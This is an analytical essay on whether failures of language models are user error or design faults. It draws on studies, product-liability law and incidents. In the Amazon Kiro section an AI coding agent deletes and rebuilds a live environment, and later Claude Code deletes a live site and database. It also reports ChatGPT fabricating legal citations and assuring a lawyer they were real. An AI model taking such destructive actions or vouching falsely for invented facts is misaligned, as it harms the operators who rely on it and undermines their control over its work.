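Another part of the study gives the user-error reply some support. Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with copies of GPT-4o told to play patients with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients consulted the same three models and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, so a different user could get better results from them. Leaving out the location of a pain is also a specific mistake, and anyone can test whether it mattered by adding the location and asking again.

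The study found that people using a model did much worse than the model alone. Explaining the whole difference by saying "the users did it wrong" mostly restates the result, without specifying what they should have done.

User error also doesn't explain why the control group named more conditions. Participants were randomly assigned, so those with search engines were presumably just as careless and knew just as little medicine. The reasoning is the same as in comparing three phones held in one hand, but here the data were published. A defender also can't say the product was meant for better users, because the participants resembled the general public (what a maker owes that public is a separate question). Doctors interview patients because patients don't know which symptoms matter.

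Earlier evidence suggests that people don't easily learn to prompt better by themselves. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues watched ten people with little prompting experience try to improve a chatbot by rewriting its instructions. The participants tried changes ad hoc instead of testing systematically, drew general conclusions from single successes or failures, and expected instructions to work as they would on a person. A study of ten people using an early model is thin evidence about users today, but the medical conversations show similar habits. Several users mainly asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

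The medical study also has limits. Participants read about an illness instead of having one, and earned £2.25, so they may have tried less hard than someone in pain, although the same was true of the control group. Data collection ended in October 2024, and current models are far better than the three in the study. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether ordinary users would benefit. Their results are good evidence that a knowledgeable model can leave its users no better off, but they don't show how a patient would do with a chatbot in late 2026.

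### Sixteen programmers on familiar code

People who know their subject should find it easier to describe a problem and recognise a bad answer. METR tested this with sixteen experienced programmers between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It paid them $150 an hour to work on software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code.

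The programmers listed 246 tasks that needed doing, which took about two hours each. The equivalent of a coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because they defined each task before the coin flip, they couldn't make AI look better by choosing easier work for it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in language model, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

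The programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the 19% estimate adjusts for the AI tasks being slightly harder, according to the programmers' own forecasts.

The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but measurements showed that it had increased their time by 19% on average. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%. People in the medical study may have overestimated AI in a similar way, since those who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, even though they had done no better.

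The recordings and interviews suggest where the time went. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time on AI tasks reviewing and cleaning up its output. One wasted at least an hour on an attempt before discarding it and writing the code by hand. Another said the model didn't know about an odd case in the data that the code had to keep handling, and that such knowledge was very hard to pass on. A defender could fairly call that missing context, but supplying it would have meant writing down years of undocumented experience.

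### Whether more practice would have helped

Willison objected that people need much more practice with these tools than they expect. He pointed out that 56% of the programmers had never used Cursor, and that the one programmer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI.

There is little evidence for this objection. AI slowed programmers who had used Cursor before about as much as those who hadn't. Leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks made little difference, and there was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours. The apparent 25% speedup after 50 hours of Cursor use came from one programmer. After the study came out, a second programmer, whom AI had slowed down, corrected their reported experience to more than 100 hours. When Becker and colleagues counted both, the speedup fell to roughly zero.

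A comment on *On METR's AI Coding RCT* adds that 14 of the 16 programmers rated themselves average or better Cursor users by the end. The expert forecasters had also been told that only a quarter of the programmers knew Cursor, and they still predicted large time savings. So if the tool did need long practice, the experts hadn't known it either. Two people are far too few to show what hundreds of hours would do, and Becker and colleagues think a high skill ceiling is plausible. But the trial rules out fairly well that these programmers were unusually bad at using AI.

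### METR's second attempt

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. This time the results leaned the other way. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included a 9% slowdown, so the figures alone don't prove a speedup.

METR doesn't much trust these results, because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Of those who did take part, 30–50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One programmer finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI.

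An invented example shows how much this could distort the result. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. Over all ten it saves 27.5%, but if the programmer keeps those three out of the experiment, it will measure a saving of only 5%.

METR therefore thinks its new estimates are likely a lower bound and that programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. Asking people directly is not an easy substitute, because the first group was so wrong about its own speed. When METR (2026) surveyed people on the question that spring, it warned that respondents struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

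The tools have improved greatly since the first trial. METR's separate measurements of how long a task models can complete also show this, as does the way companies now use the tools. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 accepted code changes a week with no human-written code. Anyone who cites the 19% slowdown as a fact about AI in late 2026 is making the same mistake as critics who judge AI by an old free model.

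Better models also change what counts as a lack of skill. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that later models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3 could do vastly more with less guidance. If the same person gets better results from a newer model with less guidance, at least some of the skill they needed before was compensating for the older model's weaknesses.

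### The futzing fraction

Even when good prompting works, it takes time. Glyph (2025), in *The Futzing Fraction*, proposed a formula for whether that time is worth spending. ("Futzing" is American slang for fiddling with something.)

$$FF = \frac{W + I + C + E}{P \times H}$$

$W$ is the time it takes to write a prompt, $I$ the time the model takes to answer, and $C$ the time it takes to check the answer. $E$ is the price of one attempt, converted into minutes of a worker's pay. $P$ is the chance that an attempt finishes the job, and $H$ is how long the job would take without AI. On average it takes $1/P$ attempts to succeed. The model saves time if the result is below 1 and wastes time if it is above 1.

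Glyph's example is a job that takes 45 minutes without a model. With one, writing the prompt takes 5 minutes, the model takes 1 minute, and checking takes 5 minutes. The model's price is equivalent to about a second of time, so each attempt takes about 11 minutes in total. Two attempts take 22 minutes, or 0.49 of the original time. Four take 0.98 of the original time, which saves almost nothing, and five take 55 minutes, or 1.22 times the original.

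A defender's advice can be correct and still not worth following. Suppose a vague prompt takes 2 minutes to write and works a quarter of the time, while a careful one takes 15 minutes and works 90% of the time. If the other steps take the same time for both, the formula gives about 32 minutes per finished job for the vague prompt and 23 for the careful one. The careful prompt therefore saves about 22 minutes on a job that takes 45 minutes by hand, but on a job that takes 20, neither prompt is worth writing. *Against Vibes* (Bowman, 2026) similarly concludes that models are most useful when a task is easy to describe but tedious to do.

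Glyph expects people to misjudge these numbers in the model's favour. People easily forget ten wasted minutes but remember a prompt that replaced four hours of work, even if it came after six hours of failures. This would help explain why METR's programmers felt faster than they were.

Glyph's assumptions lean the other way in places, though. His claim that $P$ starts at 50% and goes down from there is a guess, and newer models make it less plausible. He also counts the model's running time as lost, but some programmers in METR's second experiment worked on something else while they waited. His example is a short job, whereas one of those programmers avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI, a fraction of about 0.1.

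Sometimes one person saves time by using a model and another has to check the output. *Vibe Coding* cites data the company Faros collected from 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual gains from AI had persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. These figures don't show that the teams lost out overall, because the gains may outweigh even a large percentage increase in something rare. But they show why a developer can honestly report saving time while a colleague who reviews the code disagrees.

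### When to ask again

Mike Caulfield, known for teaching people to check claims online, argues that users often give up on a model too early. In a passage quoted in the blog post *sorting prompt*, he says a supposedly wrong response is often "merely a first pass at describing the beliefs out there". He recommends a second pass that doesn't push the model towards either answer.

Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate*, describes an example from Caulfield involving a photograph that people wrongly share as one of Shirley Slade. Google's AI Mode, which searches the web before it answers, usually avoided this error but occasionally repeated it. When Caulfield asked for the evidence for and against the photo being a real one of her, the reply began neutrally and ended with a firm conclusion that it was fake. The wrong answer had accurately summarised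 web pages that were themselves wrong, so asking the model to weigh the sources was a sensible remedy.

The wording of the follow-up matters. On his blog, *The End(s) of Argument*, Caulfield reports a very small test in which "Are you sure?" was a bad question. *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness* had already found that simple repeated prompting made older models apologise, lose accuracy and become overconfident. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) wrote that the field still lacked a clear way to measure when repeated prompting helps and when it hurts.

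Caulfield denies that users need to know the right answer before they can do this well. He is right that anyone can ask for the evidence on both sides. But people have to suspect an answer before they question it, unless they question every answer, which adds work each time. They also have to decide when to stop. Caulfield suggests stopping when no new explanations appear and the evidence increasingly favours one of them, but users still have to judge that evidence.

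Glyph describes what happens when the user can't recognise a wrong answer. A junior programmer asks a model how part of a system works, gets a wrong explanation and builds on it. The programmer eventually takes a more confused question to a senior colleague, who has to sort out the confusion, and both of them lose time.

A user who misses errors also finishes sooner. Let $p$ be the chance that each answer is right and $d$ the chance that the user recognises a wrong one. Assume that the user accepts every right answer and tries again after spotting a wrong one, and that the attempts are independent. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

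$$\frac{(1-p)(1-d)}{p + (1-p)(1-d)}$$

Suppose half of all answers are right and each attempt takes 11 minutes, as in Glyph's example. An expert who catches 90% of the errors needs about 20 minutes per job and accepts a wrong answer 9% of the time. A beginner who catches 20% of them needs about 12 minutes but accepts a wrong answer 44% of the time. The beginner finishes sooner and so has less reason to complain about the tool, even though the results are less trustworthy. A defender of the tool who already knows an answer was wrong can easily say the beginner should have asked again.

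Asking the model again also can't give it a fact that only the user has. The person GPT-4o told to lie down in a dark room could have asked for the evidence for and against the headache being harmless, and the model might have reconsidered the stiff neck. But it still wouldn't have known that the pain came on suddenly unless it asked how the pain began.

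## Who is responsible when an expected use fails

When a patient doesn't mention that a headache came on suddenly and a chatbot doesn't ask, both the patient and the chatbot's developer help cause the bad advice that follows. Most failures have several causes, so a user who contributed to one isn't necessarily to blame for it. Blame also depends on who could have foreseen the failure, who could have prevented it with reasonable effort or expense, and what each side had led the other to expect.

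### Wheels, flaps and "pilot error"

During the Second World War, American pilots kept retracting their wheels just after landing, which dropped their planes onto their bellies. The usual explanation was pilot error, and the pilots had moved the wrong control. In 1943 Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist with the US Army Air Forces, looked at the cockpits and found that in the B-17 bomber and some other aircraft, the control for the wheels was next to one that looked and felt much the same. It worked the flaps, the wing panels that help a plane fly slowly, so a pilot who meant to raise the flaps could easily raise the wheels. In the C-47 transport, the two controls were apart and worked differently, and pilots didn't make this mistake.

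Chapanis attached a small rubber-tyred wheel to the landing-gear control and a flap-shaped wedge to the flap control. In *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, Roscoe (1997) reports that pilots of the altered planes stopped retracting their wheels on the ground. Pilots had not been randomly assigned to aircraft, so the C-47 comparison alone might have reflected better pilots or easier flights. But the errors stopped with the new knobs, which changed neither the pilots nor their training.

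Paul Fitts and Richard Jones studied such mistakes more widely in their 1947 report, *Analysis of Factors Contributing to 460 "Pilot-Error" Experiences*. They asked pilots to describe an error with a cockpit control that they had made or seen someone else make. In half the accounts, the pilot had used one control in place of another. Setting a control wrongly and forgetting to use one each made up another 18%. Fitts and Jones concluded that designers could prevent a large share of these errors by fitting the equipment to its users. The pilots chose which errors to describe, so the percentages don't show how often each kind happened in the air. But carelessness is a poor explanation when so many trained pilots describe the same few confusions.

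The cognitive scientist Don Norman turned this into a general principle in *The Design of Everyday Things*, first published in 1988. He argued that when many people make the same error with a product, the designer should suspect the product. He also distinguished slips, in which someone intends the right action but does another, from mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong. The B-17 pilots made slips. Dana, the bookkeeper whose coding assistant received only ten rows of her file, made a mistake, because she acted sensibly on a false belief about what data the model had.

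Repeated errors don't always mean a design is bad. People often cut themselves with kitchen knives, but any knife that can cut an onion can also cut a finger. Likewise, a chat window that accepts any request will receive some vague ones. Norman also treated deliberate violations separately from errors, because someone who knowingly takes a risk isn't confused about it. Repeated errors count most heavily against a maker when a cheap change would prevent them without making the product less useful, as the rubber wheel did.

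### How product law treats misuse

Judges have faced the same problem with cars. In 1964 Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when it crashed head-on, and the impact pushed the steering mechanism back into his head. General Motors argued that it had no duty to design for collisions because they are not part of a car's intended use. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court rejected this argument because collisions are a foreseeable part of driving, whoever causes them. General Motors wasn't liable for the crash itself, but it could be liable for injuries that a reasonable design would have prevented.

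American product law varies by state, but courts generally recognise three kinds of defect: a manufacturing fault in a single item, an unreasonably dangerous design, and inadequate instructions or warnings. The American Law Institute's influential 1998 summary of the law says that a warning isn't enough where the maker could reasonably have designed the danger out. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a reasonably foreseeable use, or if its risks outweigh its benefits.

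In California, misuse completely defeats a product liability claim only when it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and was therefore the sole cause of the harm. Ordinary carelessness only reduces the compensation. If a jury puts the loss at \$100,000 and the user's share of the responsibility at 30%, the user receives \$70,000. Jurors can therefore divide responsibility between the user and the maker, whereas people who argue about language models online usually try to assign all of it to one of them.

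The European Union's Directive 2024/2853, which replaces product liability rules from 1985, applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, whether people install it or use it over the internet. A court must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective. The directive's preamble extends this to misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. According to the preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Companies can't escape liability through their contract terms, although a court may reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault.

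Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. But a court can order a company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules could matter a great deal for language models, since users see so little of the harness.

The directive still doesn't cover many complaints about language models. It compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not for purely financial losses, so Dana's charity couldn't use it to recover money lost through wrong totals. The preamble also excludes information as such, including the contents of an e-book. Courts will have to decide when a chatbot's bad advice is a software defect rather than merely bad information.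 American claimants face limits too. A federal court in New York dismissed claims about addictive platform design because the state's product law requires physical injury, according to an article by defence lawyers on Mondaq.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They alleged that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in his messages.

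OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death in a court filing that November. The filing listed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" among the possible causes, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the company also said he had ignored several of the chatbot's requests to seek help. Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* reports that OpenAI accused him of breaking its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. The company also pointed to a help page that advises users to verify ChatGPT's answers independently. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was trying to shift the blame onto a boy who had used ChatGPT in the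 way it was programmed to act.

OpenAI's argument has some force. A suicide can have many causes, some of which predate any conversation with a chatbot, and the family must show that the product contributed. No company can anticipate every way around a safeguard. Someone who deliberately gets past one differs from a pilot who grabs the wrong lever by mistake, and OpenAI's case would be stronger if the safeguards were hard to defeat.

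But the filing's list mixes uses that OpenAI had prohibited with uses that it couldn't foresee. A company can prohibit something it expects to happen, and a rule against bypassing safeguards suggests that OpenAI expected people to try. OpenAI could also foresee that some of the teenagers who use a popular chatbot would be in distress. If the monitoring system flagged this user's messages, as the family alleges, OpenAI also had information about him in particular. Advice to verify answers, though sensible for someone checking a date, offers little protection to a person in a crisis.

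The outcome should therefore depend heavily on how the safeguards responded, how easily a teenager could get around them, what OpenAI could have done after the alleged flags, and whether that would have helped. The terms of use can't settle these factual questions by themselves.

The courts have not yet given a general answer. In February 2026 a Californian court ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI be coordinated, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The Raine family had opposed the move. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, written from the plaintiffs' side, says the cases all allege that GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, is a defective product. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman in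 San Francisco. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from the same day, describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules for products, though the families also claim negligence. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about another company's chatbot, the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned particular design features. That early ruling decided whether the claims could proceed, not whether the chatbot was defective.

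The National Law Review article adds that developers often can't trace a model's answer to any particular piece of programming. A plaintiff may then struggle to show which design would have been safer. This is a serious problem for a complaint about one strange sentence, but less so for complaints about features that somebody chose, such as whether the software ends a conversation about suicide or alerts anyone to it. A plaintiff can propose a different choice without explaining how the model picked each word.

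### Amazon and the Kiro outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had a smaller failure in December 2025. It did little harm, but it is a useful case because Amazon took a public position on whether the user or the AI was at fault. Most of what outsiders know comes from a Financial Times report the following February. According to The Decoder's account, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes. Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. A system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours.

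Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and Kiro, Amazon's AI tool, requests authorisation by default before it acts. In a statement on its own site, Amazon added that the outage affected only one service, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one region, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Employees told the Financial Times of a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

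Engineers have good reasons to think about the outage as Amazon did. They assume that any person or program will sometimes do something destructive, so they limit what each one can delete. An engineer or a badly written script with excessive permissions could have wiped the same system. Correcting the permissions protects against these mistakes as well as Kiro's, so on this view, blaming the AI would draw attention away from the repair that prevents the most outages. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

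That is a strong argument about what to fix first, but it doesn't establish that AI played no part. Excessive permissions explain why the deletion was possible. They don't explain why Kiro chose to delete a working system. Let $b$ be the chance that whoever or whatever makes a change has excessive permissions, and $d$ the chance of a destructive choice when it does. The chance of an outage of this kind is then

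$$R = b \times d$$

Suppose permissions are too broad in 2% of changes, and an engineer with such permissions makes a destructive choice once in a thousand changes, which gives one outage per 50,000 changes. If an agent makes such choices five times as often, the same permission problem produces one outage per 10,000. Amazon's remark that the same thing "could occur with any developer tool" is true in both cases, because it only requires the rate of destructive choices to be above zero. Amazon may be right that its AI tools are no worse, but it didn't publish the counts needed to check.

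The Financial Times account also weakens the comparison with other tools. AWS reportedly treated the AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave them the same permissions. In both incidents, according to the account, the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which similar changes made by hand would usually require.

It would also help to know what the engineer saw. If Kiro displayed its plan to delete the environment and the engineer approved it, the engineer made a serious mistake. If the engineer had allowed Kiro to proceed without asking, the mistake was the earlier decision to trust it that far. One senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests the second case. The same employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

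AWS afterwards introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to its live systems. These measures can be consistent with its claim of user error, despite The Decoder's doubts, because peer review catches human errors too and companies should be able to improve their safeguards without admitting fault. But the new rule does show that AWS could have prevented the failure without relying on every engineer to be careful. If an engineer misses one dangerous change in 20 and a colleague independently misses the same proportion, only one in 400 gets past both. The benefit is smaller if both rely on the agent's own summary.

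In this case the user was an Amazon employee. Amazon built Kiro, controlled the permissions and, according to Engadget, set a goal for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. So even if "user error" is accurate, the blame stays within Amazon.

Amazon came close to accepting this in March 2026, after a run of failures on its shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the company's explanation that only one incident had involved AI tools and none had involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have" (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). It is hard to see how an agent's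 bad advice could be unrelated to AI. But the remark about broader impact is much the same as the lesson Chapanis drew from the B-17, that people will make errors and the system's designers decide how much damage an error can do.

### Bennett's dilemma

What a maker can expect of its users depends partly on whom it invites to use the product. In *Let's talk about LLMs*, James Bennett complains that advocates of coding with language models tell programmers that it takes a lot of practice and that anyone who delays will be left behind, yet also promise that people who have never programmed can get working software by describing what they want in plain language. Bennett objects that these newcomers won't know how to write a specification, prepare files of instructions or get several agents to review one another's work, all skills that advocates call essential.

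He expects most newcomers to get something that plainly doesn't work. He is more afraid of a program that seems to work and later leaks confidential records or gets a company's finances subtly wrong. Better models probably make the obvious failures rarer, so a larger share of the remaining failures are hidden ones, which beginners are least able to catch.

Advocates can answer that different people make these two claims about different products. The essay that compared coding agents with Vim called them tools for software engineers, and its author isn't bound by another company's promises to shopkeepers. The amount of skill needed also depends on the job. Anyone can take a decent photograph with a phone, but couples still hire wedding photographers. A beginner might make a good rota for a sports club but be unable to make a safe system for patient records. Most useful tools are somewhere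 between the exclusive club and the tool for everyone that Bennett presents as the only choices.

His dilemma does apply when one company makes both claims about one product. A company that advertises to people without experience can't fairly blame them for lacking it when they fail. The dilemma also applies to an individual defender who cites one beginner's success as evidence that a tool is easy to use, then explains another's failure by saying the tool takes skill.

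Bennett also has a deeper reason for doubt, from *No Silver Bullet*, a 1986 essay by the computer scientist Fred Brooks. Brooks thought that deciding exactly what software should do was harder than writing the code. Someone who wants a booking system for a village hall, for example, has to decide what happens when two groups ask for the same evening. Bennett concludes that beginners will still need to think like programmers. But people who hire a programmer have never needed to, because a good programmer asks about the double booking, or chooses a sensible rule and mentions it. If a company sells its product as a replacement for the programmer, customers can reasonably expect the product to raise such questions, which makes an omission from the prompt a weaker excuse for failure.

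### What makers owe

A maker's advertising should match what ordinary customers can expect. An expert's best result is a poor basis for a promise to everyone, as the trial of medical chatbots with ordinary adults suggests. Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026 partly over such promises. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims, but also that it falsely presented its product as "trustworthy and reliable". The courts have yet to test these allegations. If they are true, then in the help page it cited against the Raine family, OpenAI was asking users to discount an impression it had created itself.

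Many people never change default settings, so a company that makes a weaker model the default is responsible for what that model does. For agents, the most important default is when they stop and ask. Amazon deserves some credit for making Kiro ask before acting, but constant requests can make people careless. If an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in a thousand is dangerous, the user will see a dangerous one about every ten days, and by then will probably have stopped reading the requests. A better default would let the agent act without asking when the user can easily undo the result, and require approval only for actions such as deleting a database.

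A warning is useful when people can tell from it what to do differently. "This assistant can make mistakes" applies to every answer, so it can't help a user decide which ones to check. The message "Only the first ten rows of your file were read" would have shown Dana exactly what had gone wrong. If a maker could show the second message but shows only the first, its claim that the user should have known about the problem is weak.

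### What professional users owe

Professionals have fewer excuses because they can usually control more of the harness, they know more about what can go wrong, and other people rely on their work. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using the coding agent Claude Code to update a website when the agent deleted the live site, including a database with years of course data. Nolan traces this to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the agent unable to distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev later recovered the data with help from AWS. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it both make and carry out the changes.

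Grigorev's account is a fair use of the user-error reply, partly because he gave it himself and named the checks he had removed. Claude Code has settings that make it ask before acting, but many programmers loosen them to save time, and a maker can foresee that too. Even though Grigorev admitted his part, Anthropic, which makes the tool, may still have been able to prevent the deletion.

A quick look at the output is often not enough. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a company that sells code review software, told Nolan about AI-written code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the company's systems. It might have passed a quick review, but it would have brought down the database. Bennett describes a more public case, in which the internet company Cloudflare rebuilt Next.js, a widely used tool for making websites, with some AI agents writing the code and others reviewing it.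 The first release couldn't run even the basic default application and reportedly had many security problems. The team had carried over tests feature by feature, which covered normal use but missed some of the tests for what happens when things go wrong. Experienced engineers released this software despite having a review process, so a professional's duty must include checking the cases that matter most.

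In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its assurance. Anyone with access to a legal database could have discovered within minutes that the cases didn't exist. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm \$5,000, explaining that lawyers may use AI tools but must make sure their filings are accurate. The ruling dealt with the lawyers' duties to the court and left open what duties OpenAI might have to people who believe such an assurance.

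Employers have to leave time for checking. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were relying on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". If a manager sets targets for AI use and output but allows no extra hours for review, it is foreseeable that engineers will skip checks, and the manager shares the blame with those who do.

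## Disputes in which the cause was later found

In most online arguments about a model's failure, nobody finds out what went wrong, because the critic moves on and the defender has only a screenshot. Four disputes left enough evidence for outsiders to check, at least in part, whether the user was at fault. These disputes can't show how often users are at fault, because they aren't a representative sample. People investigated them because well-known critics or many customers complained, whereas someone who forgot to attach a file usually notices and tells nobody.

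Several of these disputes involve evaluation artifacts, which are apparent failures or successes that come from how someone built or scored a test.

### Grape juice and GPT-3

In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and computer scientist Ernest Davis set out to show that OpenAI's new model had a poor grasp of the world. OpenAI hadn't given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts, most of which were the openings of short stories for GPT-3 to continue. In the best known, "you" pour a glass of cranberry juice, absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice, can't smell the result because of a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another story, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw.

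Defenders objected to the prompts. GPT-3 was continuing a story, and a story that mentions an odd mixture, a failed attempt to smell it and a thirsty drinker seems to be heading for a poisoning. The death may have been reasonable fiction rather than a mistake about chemistry. In one of several stranger stories, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask to share a neighbour's spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant.

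In notes to their full list of prompts, Marcus and Davis wrote that they had designed the prompts to be difficult. They had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and had dropped the ones it handled well, but they kept no record of those. Of the 157 that remained, they counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and they warned that these numbers were "essentially meaningless". The few examples in the article therefore show that GPT-3 could go badly wrong, but not how often it did.

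Marcus and Davis expected the reply that the prompt was at fault, and published a retest. They told GPT-3 that its job was to judge whether mixtures were dangerous, repeated the grape juice story, and offered two answers, "dangerous" and "safe". It chose "safe". Guessing would give the right answer half the time, so this is weak evidence that GPT-3 had any information about juice. Changing the ingredient is more informative, and the full list includes a version with suntan lotion in place of grape juice. GPT-3 wrote only that the drink tasted kind of funny. A model that describes the drinker dying after grape juice but not after suntan lotion doesn't seem to track what is poisonous. But in another grape juice run the drinker survived, and a few random samples can't establish a pattern.

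Marcus and Davis mainly answered that a user can't know beforehand which wording will work. That is a good point about reliability, even if Branwen was right that failed prompts never prove a lack of knowledge. But they also claimed that GPT-3 learned correlations between words "and nothing more". A few stories, chosen because GPT-3 failed on them, are poor support for such a broad claim.

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, tried the published examples on a newer version of GPT-3 and found that it handled most of them sensibly. The economist Gary Smith had noticed a similar change that March. When he gave GPT-3 the story about the wide table, it now suggested serving dinner in the dining room.

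Alexander argued that larger models would keep overcoming the failures that critics collected. His retest is evidence against the view that such failures are built into this kind of system. It can't show that the 2020 model would have succeeded with a better prompt, because he tested a different model. It also doesn't show that size alone made the difference, because OpenAI had also changed how it trained the model.

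In January 2022 Smith asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. Two replies were yes, one was no, and one was a question about whether he had a TV. In March he asked twice and got the same sensible answer both times. He had read that OpenAI employed about 40 contractors as "labelers", and concluded that they were correcting embarrassing answers by hand. OpenAI told the reporter Katyanna Quach that it did not hire people to edit the model's answers. The contractors had produced examples for training a new version, InstructGPT, to follow requests. Smith accepted that he had been mistaken.

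His suspicion had some basis. Outsiders couldn't inspect the training data, and a later model may well have been trained on the 2020 article, including its explanation of why cranberry and grape juice is harmless. Good answers to the published stories are therefore weaker evidence of progress than good answers to new stories of the same kind.

Marcus and Davis were right that people couldn't depend on GPT-3 in 2020, though their examples measured its abilities badly, as their critics said. OpenAI's fix is also evidence against the user-error reply, because OpenAI trained the model to handle plain requests, so users no longer had to write a question as the start of a suitable document.

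### Eight disks and an impossible river

Apple researchers joined the critics in 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues). The paper tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles that the researchers could make harder one step at a time.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks this takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. In the river-crossing puzzle, several actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The models had to list every move, and a program checked each one. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain size,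 which Shojaee and colleagues called a "complete accuracy collapse". Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit.

The best-known objection came in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short comment that Alex Lawsen published that June and that Claude Opus mostly wrote. The supposed user error here was in how the researchers had set the test. Lawsen pointed out that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had included these unsolvable cases and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

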